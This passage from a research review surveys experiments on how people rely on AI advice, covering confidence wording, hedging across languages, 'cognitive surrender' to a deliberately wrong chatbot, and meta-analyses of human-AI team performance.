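In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, the models also wrote versions of their explanations that said they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's estimates rose with each level of stated confidence, whatever the model's real confidence.

The researchers then used their existing data to estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the responses where it did. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from there to 75%, and "sure" above that. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, and on the trivia questions, people's estimates became better calibrated than the model's own confidence.

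The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which probably exaggerates the benefit. But the average result over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5 was still better than the result for the ordinary explanations, with an AUROC of 0.65 instead of 0.59 and a calibration error of 0.20 instead of 0.26. Another experiment, which reworded the ordinary explanations without varying their length, gave similar results.

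However, matching the wording did not improve people's own answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants answered each question after seeing the model's answer, and 82% of the time they gave the same one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Better wording helped participants see which answers to doubt, but they didn't know enough to correct those answers. Someone who could look up the doubtful answers would have gained more.

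### Why the same hedge means different things in different languages

Most research on how people read hedges has used English. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models on about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted the models to include a phrase expressing confidence in each answer. Human raters classified GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong, and a program trained on their ratings classified the Llama models' phrases.

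Strongly worded answers were often wrong. On average across the languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The average was 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one, and neither Llama model was significantly more accurate when its wording was strong.

Rathi and colleagues measured reliance with the method from *Rel-A.I* (2024), which records what people do instead of asking how much they trust the AI. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages (French, German and Japanese). Each person saw 30 geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, with only the start of the AI's reply to each, and chose whether to use the AI's answer or look up the answer themselves later. This let the researchers compare how the same person responded in each language.

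The table shows how often people relied on strongly worded answers and how often such answers from GPT-4o were wrong. The last row is the product of these two rates, an estimate of how often a strongly worded answer would be both wrong and relied on.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
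| Wrong and relied on | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases were weak. But Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging may not protect them.

Rathi and colleagues' explanation is that phrases like "I think" and "maybe" are a normal part of Japanese speech, so listeners take them less seriously as signs of doubt. Suppose speakers are sure of half of what they say. If they hedge 20% of the statements they are sure of and 80% of the rest, a listener who hears a hedge can infer a 20% chance that the speaker is sure. If they hedge 70% of the statements they are sure of and 90% of the rest, that chance rises to 44%.

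This may be only part of the explanation, because people relied more on Japanese answers with every kind of confidence phrase, including strong ones. The table also can't show which speakers face the most risk overall, because the last row covers only strongly worded answers and doesn't account for how often a model gives them. Still, a developer who tested hedges only on English speakers could easily misjudge how well hedges work in Japanese.

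### When confidence labels point the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer.

The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. On eight, its confidence label was what the paper calls calibrated, meaning high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. The label was reversed on seven and medium on the other five.

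People's accuracy rose by 0.20 after they saw the AI's suggestion on puzzles with calibrated labels, and by 0.02 on those with reversed labels. These gains are differences between two accuracy rates, so the 20% and 2% reported in the paper are percentage points. In an earlier pilot, people solved about 26% of the puzzles alone. A gain of 20 percentage points would raise that to about 46%, while a relative gain of 20% would raise it only to about 31%.

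The small gain doesn't show the effect of ordinary overconfidence, because these labels were reversed. An overconfident model may still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

Everyone in the experiment also saw the same AI, so it didn't compare a good AI with a bad one. The AI's high and low confidence labels were right eight times and wrong seven times, which made them almost useless overall. The results suggest that people mostly believed the labels, which helped on some puzzles and not on others. The puzzles came in a fixed order and differed between the two conditions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

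Low confidence in a right answer was especially harmful. When the AI gave the right answer with low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer kept it more often than they switched to the AI's, but when the AI's confidence was high, they switched more often than not. High confidence in a wrong answer also misled people, but most of those who had started with the right answer kept it.

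People rated the AI's advice as more useful when it was given with high confidence than with low confidence (2.48 versus 1.87 out of 4). Whether the confidence label was calibrated made much less difference (2.21 versus 2.09). A developer who relied on such ratings would have a reason to make an AI sound more confident, whether or not it was right.

### Why calibrated confidence has to vary

As the AI that attaches "80%" to every answer showed, calibrated confidence doesn't always help people decide which answers to accept. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, analysed a person who follows an AI only when its answer is more likely to be right than their own. If the AI's stated confidence *c* is calibrated, and the person has a probability *h* of being right alone, the best accuracy they can reach together is the average of whichever is higher on each question:

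$$\text{team accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\,[\max(c,h)]$$

The table applies this to a person who is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. All four AIs are perfectly calibrated.

| AI | AI's accuracy | Stated confidence over 100 questions | Best policy | Team's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% on all | Always follow | 80 |
| B | 80% | 86% on 50, 74% on 50 | Always follow | 80 |
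| C | 80% | 98% on 50, 62% on 50 | Follow only at 98% | 84 |
| D | 74% | 98% on 50, 50% on 50 | Follow only at 98% | 84 |

Unlike AI A's confidence, AI B's is higher on average when its answer is right, but it never falls below 70%, so the person still does best by always following B's answers. AI C's confidence falls low enough to show when the person should use their own answer.

AI D is less accurate than AI A but leads to a better result, which Li and Steyvers call an inversion. They tested this with 110 people, who had help from AIs of varying accuracy and discrimination as they judged which colour of dot was most common. Better discrimination improved people's decisions, and in some cases a less accurate AI with better discrimination helped more than a more accurate one.

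An inversion requires the person to have some relevant knowledge to add. Someone who can only guess should follow the AI even when its confidence is low, so the team is exactly as accurate as the AI. This helps explain why, in Steyvers and colleagues' study, matching the wording to the AI's confidence improved people's estimates of its accuracy but not their own answers.

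## How an available AI answer changes people's own judgment

A person's confidence in her final answer after consulting an AI is distinct from her trust in the AI. If she copies an answer from an AI that she expects to be right 80% of the time, she should be 80% sure of it. If she had already reached the same answer alone, she should be more confident. In the earlier example, the AI was right 80% of the time and the person 70% of the time. Both were right on 56 of 100 cases and both were wrong on 6. If each case has only two possible answers, they agree on those 62 cases and are right on about 90% of them.

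People can therefore reasonably feel surer after consulting an AI. But it is a problem if they feel just as sure when the AI is wrong. Researchers can test for this by controlling when the AI errs.

### Puzzles with a hidden switch

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three such experiments with a total of 1,372 people. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

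Participants with AI could ask a chatbot (GPT-4o) for help as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the intuitive wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. It behaved normally on any other topic.

In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, and did so on just over half of the puzzles. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The table shows how many puzzles people solved in this study and in Study 3, which is described below.

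| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The last two columns cover every puzzle for which the chatbot was available, whether or not people consulted it, so they understate its effect on those who did. In Study 1, people consulted it on 54.4% of the puzzles it would get right and followed it on 92.7% of those, which accounts for about 50 of the 71 percentage points of accuracy. The other 21 must come from the 45.6% of puzzles they answered without consulting it. Their accuracy on those was therefore about 45%, close to that of the group without AI. By the same reasoning, people solved only about 19% of the puzzles on which they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong.

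Participants also rated their overall confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. The average was 65.3 without AI and 77.0 with it, even though the chatbot was set to be wrong about half the time. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot. Overall, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 5 points, to about 51% of puzzles solved, and confidence by about 12 points.

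People who said they trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the wrong answers.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In Study 2, 485 people had access to the chatbot on all but one puzzle, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without AI, time pressure cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. Those without a time limit solved 80.0% when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong.

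Under time pressure, people consulted the chatbot slightly less often (on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% otherwise) and followed its wrong advice about as often. Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on it more. Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles generally, but it did not clearly make them more deferential to the chatbot.

In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had solved it. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without pay or feedback. They also followed its right advice slightly more often (92.2% versus 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more sceptical.

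Wrong advice still lowered accuracy considerably. As the table shows, people with pay and feedback solved 64.2% of puzzles without AI but only 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, a gap of 19 points. The gap was 12 points for the other group. A likely reason for the difference is that motivated people can solve more puzzles by themselves, so they have more right answers to lose. These gaps are rough because each person did only one puzzle without AI. The study also can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback, because the same people received both.

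### Offloading and "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave distinguish two ways of handing work to an AI. In cognitive offloading, a person delegates part of a task but keeps reasoning about it, like someone who uses a calculator while working through a budget. In what they call cognitive surrender, the person adopts the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny and stops thinking about the question.

To estimate how common surrender and offloading are, the researchers looked at the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted following the wrong answer as surrender, and rejecting it and finding the right one as offloading. Across the three studies, 73.2% of these cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. With pay and feedback, surrender fell to 57.9%.

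These labels imply more than the experiments measured. Someone who checked the chatbot's reasoning carefully but missed the flaw would count as having surrendered. So would someone who had already reached the same wrong answer. That must have happened often, because the chatbot gave the wrong answers that people are tempted to give on these puzzles, and people without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong in Study 1. The 79.8% who followed wrong advice therefore include many who would have been wrong anyway. The drop in accuracy compared with working alone is a better measure of how much the chatbot changed people's answers.

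### Giving up on "I don't know"

The puzzle experiments measured whether people answered correctly, but people who are unsure can also decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether an available AI answer makes people less willing to decline. They counted both blank answers and "I don't know" as declining, which they call "judgment suspension".

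In their five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the AI they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always answer the questions wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live AI sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers ran a replication with stored answers. In the replication, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and those who could ask the AI declined 3%.

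In Study 2, the researchers asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and paid some of them for accuracy. Those people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table gives the results, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two.

| | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
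|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Wrong | 55% | 89% | 46% | 81% |
| Declined | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

Without pay, the AI raised the share of wrong answers by about 34 percentage points. About 16 of those points correspond to a fall in "I don't know" answers and 18 to a fall in right answers. So the AI also led some people to give up answers they would have got right.

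People were more confident with AI, even though they were less accurate. Without AI, their average confidence of 30 was close to their accuracy of 28%. With AI, they were right 10% of the time and their confidence averaged 76. The drop in "I don't know" responses explains little of this gap in confidence. Even if everyone who declined to answer in the group without AI had reported zero confidence, average confidence among the rest of that group would have been only about 36.

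An accuracy of 10% is roughly what people would get by copying the AI every time. They would score up to 11%, because two of the AI's 18 stored answers, a green turtle and a white uniform, seem to match answers the researchers accepted as correct.

#### What payment changed

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three of their experiments. In Study 2, payment did not significantly change how often people declined, with or without AI. In Study 3, which reminded people of the payment rule before every question, the rate rose from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it, but the two increases did not differ significantly.

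Payment made people rely on the AI less. In Study 2, paid participants asked for its advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without payment. In Study 3, the averages were 4.5 and 5.3. Payment also made people with AI more accurate in every experiment that included it, but they were still less accurate than people without AI.

Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. On the Study 2 averages, people without AI lost about 1 cent per question, and access to AI increased the loss to about 6 cents. Both groups would have done better by declining every question, so people were too willing to guess even without AI.

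### Confidence that spreads to people's own answers

An AI can also affect how sure people are of answers they reach without its help. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI that showed its prediction and confidence, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so on average it was almost perfectly calibrated. People working alone were right about 64% of the time.

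In the middle stage, people stated their own prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's. Their self-confidence still moved closer to the AI's average confidence, presumably because they had seen its confidence on earlier questions. It stayed closer in the final stage, without the AI. The shift was about the same whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or decided while they watched.

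When people's confidence drifts toward the AI's, they can become worse calibrated even if the AI is well calibrated. Suppose someone is right 64% of the time and is 72% sure of her answers. If her confidence drifts up to 76%, her overconfidence grows from 8 points to 12. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were in her position, overconfident but less sure than the AI. Someone who was 90% sure would benefit from drifting down, but only 25 participants were both overconfident and surer than the AI. Before working with the AI, more confident participants tended to be slightly more accurate, but that relationship was no longer detectable afterwards.

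Higher self-confidence can also make people less willing to accept good advice. Among participants who used the AI as an adviser, those with worse-calibrated self-confidence more often rejected its correct predictions and made less accurate final decisions, though this is only a correlation. An AI that sounds confident may therefore reduce its own influence by making people more confident in themselves.

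People's self-confidence drifted less toward the AI's confidence when they found out after each prediction whether they were right. With this feedback, their self-confidence in the final stage was not significantly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start.

No group in the experiment made all 120 predictions without AI, and everyone saw an AI with the same average confidence. Some of the change may therefore be a general rise in confidence with practice, although accuracy didn't improve. A general rise can't explain why some people who began more confident than the AI became less confident. But unusually high ratings often fall when people repeat a task, so the AI may not have caused that drop. A stronger test would randomly assign people to AIs with different levels of confidence.

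### How far the results apply to ordinary use

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time and Marcoccia and colleagues' AI almost always, which is far more often than a current model would be on most everyday questions. The Study 1 figures can give a rough idea of what would happen with a better AI. If *p* is the share of puzzles the chatbot gets right, and people behave as they did in the experiment, then:

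$$\text{accuracy} = 71.0\,p + 31.5\,(1-p)$$

People without AI scored 45.8%, so access to the chatbot helps on average whenever it is right more than about 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, people would score about 69%. If their confidence stayed at 77, they would be overconfident by 8 points, compared with about 20 points for people without AI. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary use of AI makes people less accurate or more overconfident. (Whether users overestimate their own scores with AI is a separate question, covered in a later section.)

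Deferring to a source that is usually right can also be rational. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI was right 75% of the time, and people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Shaw and Nave accept this point. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave said surrendering to an AI makes sense when it is right.

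Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because their AI was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that. They got no feedback, and several leading models were frequently right when the researchers tested them on the same questions. Someone who thinks an AI is 76% likely to be right should give its answer, even if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. The experiment shows that participants' trust was badly misplaced, but not that answering was foolish given what they believed.

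Deference is harder to justify on Shaw and Nave's puzzles, because many people could have checked the answers with simple arithmetic. The results with pay and feedback suggest that some people could catch the errors but hadn't been doing so. Still, someone with nothing to gain from a right answer has little reason to check.

People also chose when to consult the AI. This affects the 79.8% figure, which describes only those who asked for help, and they tended to trust AI more. It doesn't affect the comparison between 45.8% and 31.5%, because Shaw and Nave assigned people to the groups at random and counted every puzzle. In Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, Shaw explains that they made the chatbot optional because showing people an AI's answer is not the same as letting them decide whether to ask. In their last experiment,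 Marcoccia and colleagues showed the AI's answer automatically, as many search engines do. Without pay, people declined 1% of the questions when they saw the AI's answer, compared with 35% when they had no AI.

Both studies provide good evidence that a wrong AI answer can leave people worse off than no answer at all. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports similar results from a different task, in which people made decisions about tutoring. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more errors than those who did not.

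The objections also don't explain why people felt no less sure when the AI was wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third study, people rated their confidence after each puzzle. Their ratings averaged 82.2 when the chatbot was available and 77.5 when it wasn't. People were more often right when they felt surer, but their confidence didn't differ significantly between puzzles the chatbot got right and those it got wrong.

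Marcoccia and colleagues did not test how often people say "I don't know" when the AI is usually right. People would probably say it just as rarely, and most of the answers they gave instead would be correct. The wrong answers could still do harm, especially if someone else relied on them. A manager who asks a colleague about a contract can look elsewhere if the colleague says she doesn't know, but has little reason to if the colleague confidently repeats an AI's mistake.

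People also value an AI more when they have seen it make fewer errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid an average of 27 cents to use an AI tool after seeing it make one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Rare errors can make people complacent, so the two main studies may overstate how many wrong answers people accept in ordinary use but understate how likely they are to accept any given wrong answer.

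Shaw suggested on The Capitol Forum's call that people may shift from offloading to surrender over time. Someone who sees an AI do well at coding might start to rely on it for mental health questions, where it could be much less accurate. That would fit the evidence that people carry trust from one task to the next. But participants in these experiments answered only six or seven questions of a single kind, so the idea remains untested.

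## Whether people with AI do better than either alone

A person can do better with an AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. For example, a doctor who gets 70% of diagnoses right on her own might get 76% right when she can see the suggestions of an AI that gets 80% right by itself.

Researchers ask whether people do better with AI than without it, which some papers call augmentation. A separate question is whether the team does better than either the person or the AI alone, which is called complementarity or synergy. If the law requires a doctor to make the final decision, a hospital mainly needs to know about augmentation. A company that could let the AI work alone also needs to know whether adding a person improves the result.

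Complementarity leaves out much that matters in practice. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that it is a relative standard, so two poor performers can meet it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It also ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort it takes. A team that becomes one percentage point more accurate by spending twice as long on each case would still meet the standard. Nobody can check for complementarity until the right answers are known, so it can't help a person facing a new case decide whether to believe the AI.

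### The average result across 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It covers 106 experiments reported in 74 papers, which is why other papers give its size as either 74 or 106 studies. Many experiments had several conditions, so they produced 370 effect sizes in total.

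The meta-analysis measures each effect with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means the average team would score higher than about 74% of people working alone. A *g* of −0.23 means the average team would score at about the 41st percentile of the scores it is compared with.

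| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better party | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, when people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

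AI therefore helped people on average, but the teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This comparison may be slightly harsher on the teams than it looks, because "better" means whichever scored higher in the experiment, and when the two are close, chance will sometimes inflate the higher score.

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that teams do better at creation because much of the work is routine and the AI can do it, while the person supplies the idea. Only 34 of the effect sizes came from creation tasks, and the gain on those tasks was not statistically significant, although the difference from decision tasks was.

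Whether people with AI did better than either alone depended most on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used an AI with 73% accuracy on several tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and reached 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and reached 90% with the AI, above either alone.

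Vaccaro and colleagues explain this by arguing that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The figures are consistent with this. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, and people kept any answer on which the two agreed, then when the two disagreed and one was right, people would have chosen the right answer about 86% of the time for birds but only about 61% for hotel reviews. Always following the AI in those hotel review disagreements would have been right 69% of the time.

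This pattern suggests that, as AI improves, people working with AI will outperform both the person alone and the AI alone less often, because the AI will be better than the person at more tasks. But in over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving some subtasks to the person and others to the AI. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

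### Few participants had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined all 74 papers. The typical study was a single session of 30 trials (the median), with no practice trials and no outcome feedback. Only ten papers included conditions with outcome feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over the session.

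Berger and colleagues then compared conditions with and without feedback. The table shows the team's average result relative to the better of the human or the AI alone, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Conditions with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

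When the AI explained its answers, results were much better with feedback than without it. The loss without feedback is fairly clear, but the gain with feedback is tentative because its interval includes zero. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right, and so learn which explanations to believe.

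The evidence is correlational, because none of the 74 papers randomly assigned some people to get feedback and others not to. Researchers who give feedback may also choose different tasks, such as ones where people already do well or where there is a pattern to learn. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adjusting for another feature of the studies, and the direction of the results held. That makes some alternative explanations less likely, but features that nobody recorded could still account for the results. The most promising result, for AI explanations combined with feedback, rests on only 24 effect sizes.

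Still, the argument is plausible, because in the experiment with coloured dots, people became much better at judging an overconfident AI within 50 trials, and reporting only their average accuracy would have hidden most of that improvement. Berger and colleagues found trial-by-trial data for three studies. In those studies, people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had useful signals to learn from.

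If Berger and colleagues are right, the average loss is weaker evidence of what people and AI can achieve together. It may still describe many real situations well, because chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right.

### Newer experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues' search ended in June 2023, and most of the systems it covered were traditional AI rather than generative models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating follow-up to that meta-analysis, finds the same pattern in a larger set of results. Teams did better than people alone (average *g* = 0.53 across 1,955 effect sizes) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (average *g* = −0.35 across the 171 effect sizes for which researchers had also tested the AI alone).

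The loss is larger than the earlier −0.23, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it may not have grown. Fewer than one in ten of the comparisons with people alone also included the AI alone, so most experiments can show that AI helps but not whether the person adds anything.

### Whether participants could have found the best decision

Researchers often blame the person's judgment when a team does worse than the AI alone. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) object that many experiments don't give people enough information to decide well. To find the best decision, even a perfectly rational participant would need to know how the experimenters score each choice and have some basis for judging how likely each outcome is, such as past cases that show the AI's predictions and what happened.

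Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which concluded that people's decisions were flawed. Only ten of those 39 gave participants the information they needed in at least one condition. In the other 29, participants had to guess what the experimenters wanted, and those who guessed differently were in effect solving different problems.

Hullman and colleagues also distinguish a bad decision from a bad outcome, using the example of a person who checks a weather forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, and the person loses 1 point for carrying an umbrella and 10 for getting wet. Leaving the umbrella at home loses 3 points on average, so taking it is the better decision. Someone who always takes it makes the best decision every time, but a researcher who checks only whether it rained would mark them wrong on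 70% of days.

The usual definition of over-reliance, accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, has the same problem. A person who is right 60% of the time does best to follow an AI that is right 90% of the time, unless something suggests that a particular answer is wrong. When the AI errs, the person who followed it counts as over-relying, even though following it was the best choice.

This objection weakens claims about why teams fall short, but not the finding that they do. If the AI alone scored 73% and the team 69%, the team did worse, whether the cause was poor judgment or poor instructions.

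### How researchers score reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) developed the two rates introduced earlier: relative AI reliance (adopting right advice after a wrong first answer) and relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice after a right one). Either rate is easy to misread alone. Someone who follows the AI in a random 30% of disagreements will adopt 30% of the right advice and resist 70% of the wrong advice. The two rates then add up to 100%, and only a higher total shows that the person is telling right advice from wrong.

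In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. The AI was generally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on half. People who saw only its verdict followed right advice 29.6% of the time and wrong advice 28.1% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% of cases in which people resisted wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise it, but people resisted right advice almost as often (70.4%).

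Another group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their rates were 38.9% and 69.5%, which add up to 108.4% and suggest they were slightly better at telling the AI's correct advice from its incorrect advice. Neither group did better with the AI than both people alone and the AI alone.

The rates can also mislead about whether a person should rely on the AI more or less. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 35 cases, with the AI right on 30 and the person right on five. She follows the AI on 25 of the 30 and on four of the five. She gets 26 cases right, but would have got 30 right by always following the AI. Judging by the rates alone, it seems that she should rely on the AI less, because she accepts 80% of the wrong advice and rejects only 17% of the right advice.

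Guo and colleagues' method, which found that poor discrimination was the main problem in the law school test experiment, avoids this confusion. It asks how well someone could have done while following the AI equally often but on the best possible cases:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}$$

Here *B* is the person's actual score, *R* is the ideal score, *R*₀ is the score of the better party alone, and *R*ₘ is the best score possible when following the AI as often as the person did. In the example, *B* is 26, *R* is 35 and *R*₀ is 30. The person followed the AI 29 times, which makes *R*ₘ 34. One of the nine lost answers came from following the AI at the wrong rate, and eight came from following it on the wrong cases. Dividing each number by *R* − *R*₀, which is 5, gives losses of 0.2 and 1.6. Their total is 1.8, and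 a total above 1 means the team did worse than its better member alone.

Guo and colleagues also re-analysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by adding their judgments to the AI's, so the experiment could hardly have shown complementarity.

Researchers have not settled on one way to score reliance. Raees and Papangelis identify three main approaches, including one from Schemmer and colleagues, and find little research on whether these approaches are valid across fields. Two studies that report "over-reliance" may therefore have measured different things.

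### How overlapping errors limit a team

A person who chooses between her own answer and the AI's can't be right when both are wrong. If their error rates are *e*_H and *e*_M, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the chance that both are wrong is:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_H e_M + \rho\sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\,e_M(1-e_M)}$$

The table applies this to a person and an AI who are each right 80% of the time.

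| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Best possible team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 89.6% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 83.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |

To reach these limits, the person would have to pick the right answer in every disagreement. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, studied rules that use only the two answers and each party's confidence. They found that such a rule can beat the better party only if the correlation between the two parties' errors is below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, they argue, both parties are unsure in most of the remaining disagreements, so their confidence is a poor guide to who is right.

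They tested this on 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI that classified images. When the correlation was below the threshold, combining answers by confidence beat the better member of the pair by 4.2 percentage points on average. When it was above the threshold, the gain was 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

The exact threshold is less convincing than the general pattern. Guo, Wu and Yiu say that two parties who are each right 80% of the time need a correlation below 0.8. But they derived that approximation for accuracy near 50%, and at 80% their fuller formula gives a threshold above 1, which would not rule out any correlation.

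The result is also limited to rules that combine finished answers, and does not cover conversations in which a person and an AI work out a new one. It assumes that confidence is reasonably well calibrated, but Guo, Wu and Yiu acknowledge that this is often untrue of chatbots.

### A trivia tournament where teams did better

Gor and colleagues' trivia tournaments are a clear example of people and AI doing better together than either does alone. On bonus questions, teams of up to three experienced players gave their own answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, and then chose a final answer.

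| Answer | Share right |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of their two AIs, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI answer on each question, chosen in hindsight | 77.6% |
| At least one right answer from players or AIs | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

Players gave up a right answer for a wrong AI suggestion in only 1.7% of the cases where that could have happened, and failed to adopt a right suggestion in 3.9%. When nobody had the right answer at first, discussion led to it 5.5% of the time. A rule that only chooses between existing answers could not have found it in those cases.

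Several features of the tournament probably helped. The players were experts, and people can often recognise a trivia answer they couldn't recall. The players could also compare two AIs, and whenever they said they had changed their answer because the AIs agreed, the new answer was right. They also improved with practice. When the AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% by the end.

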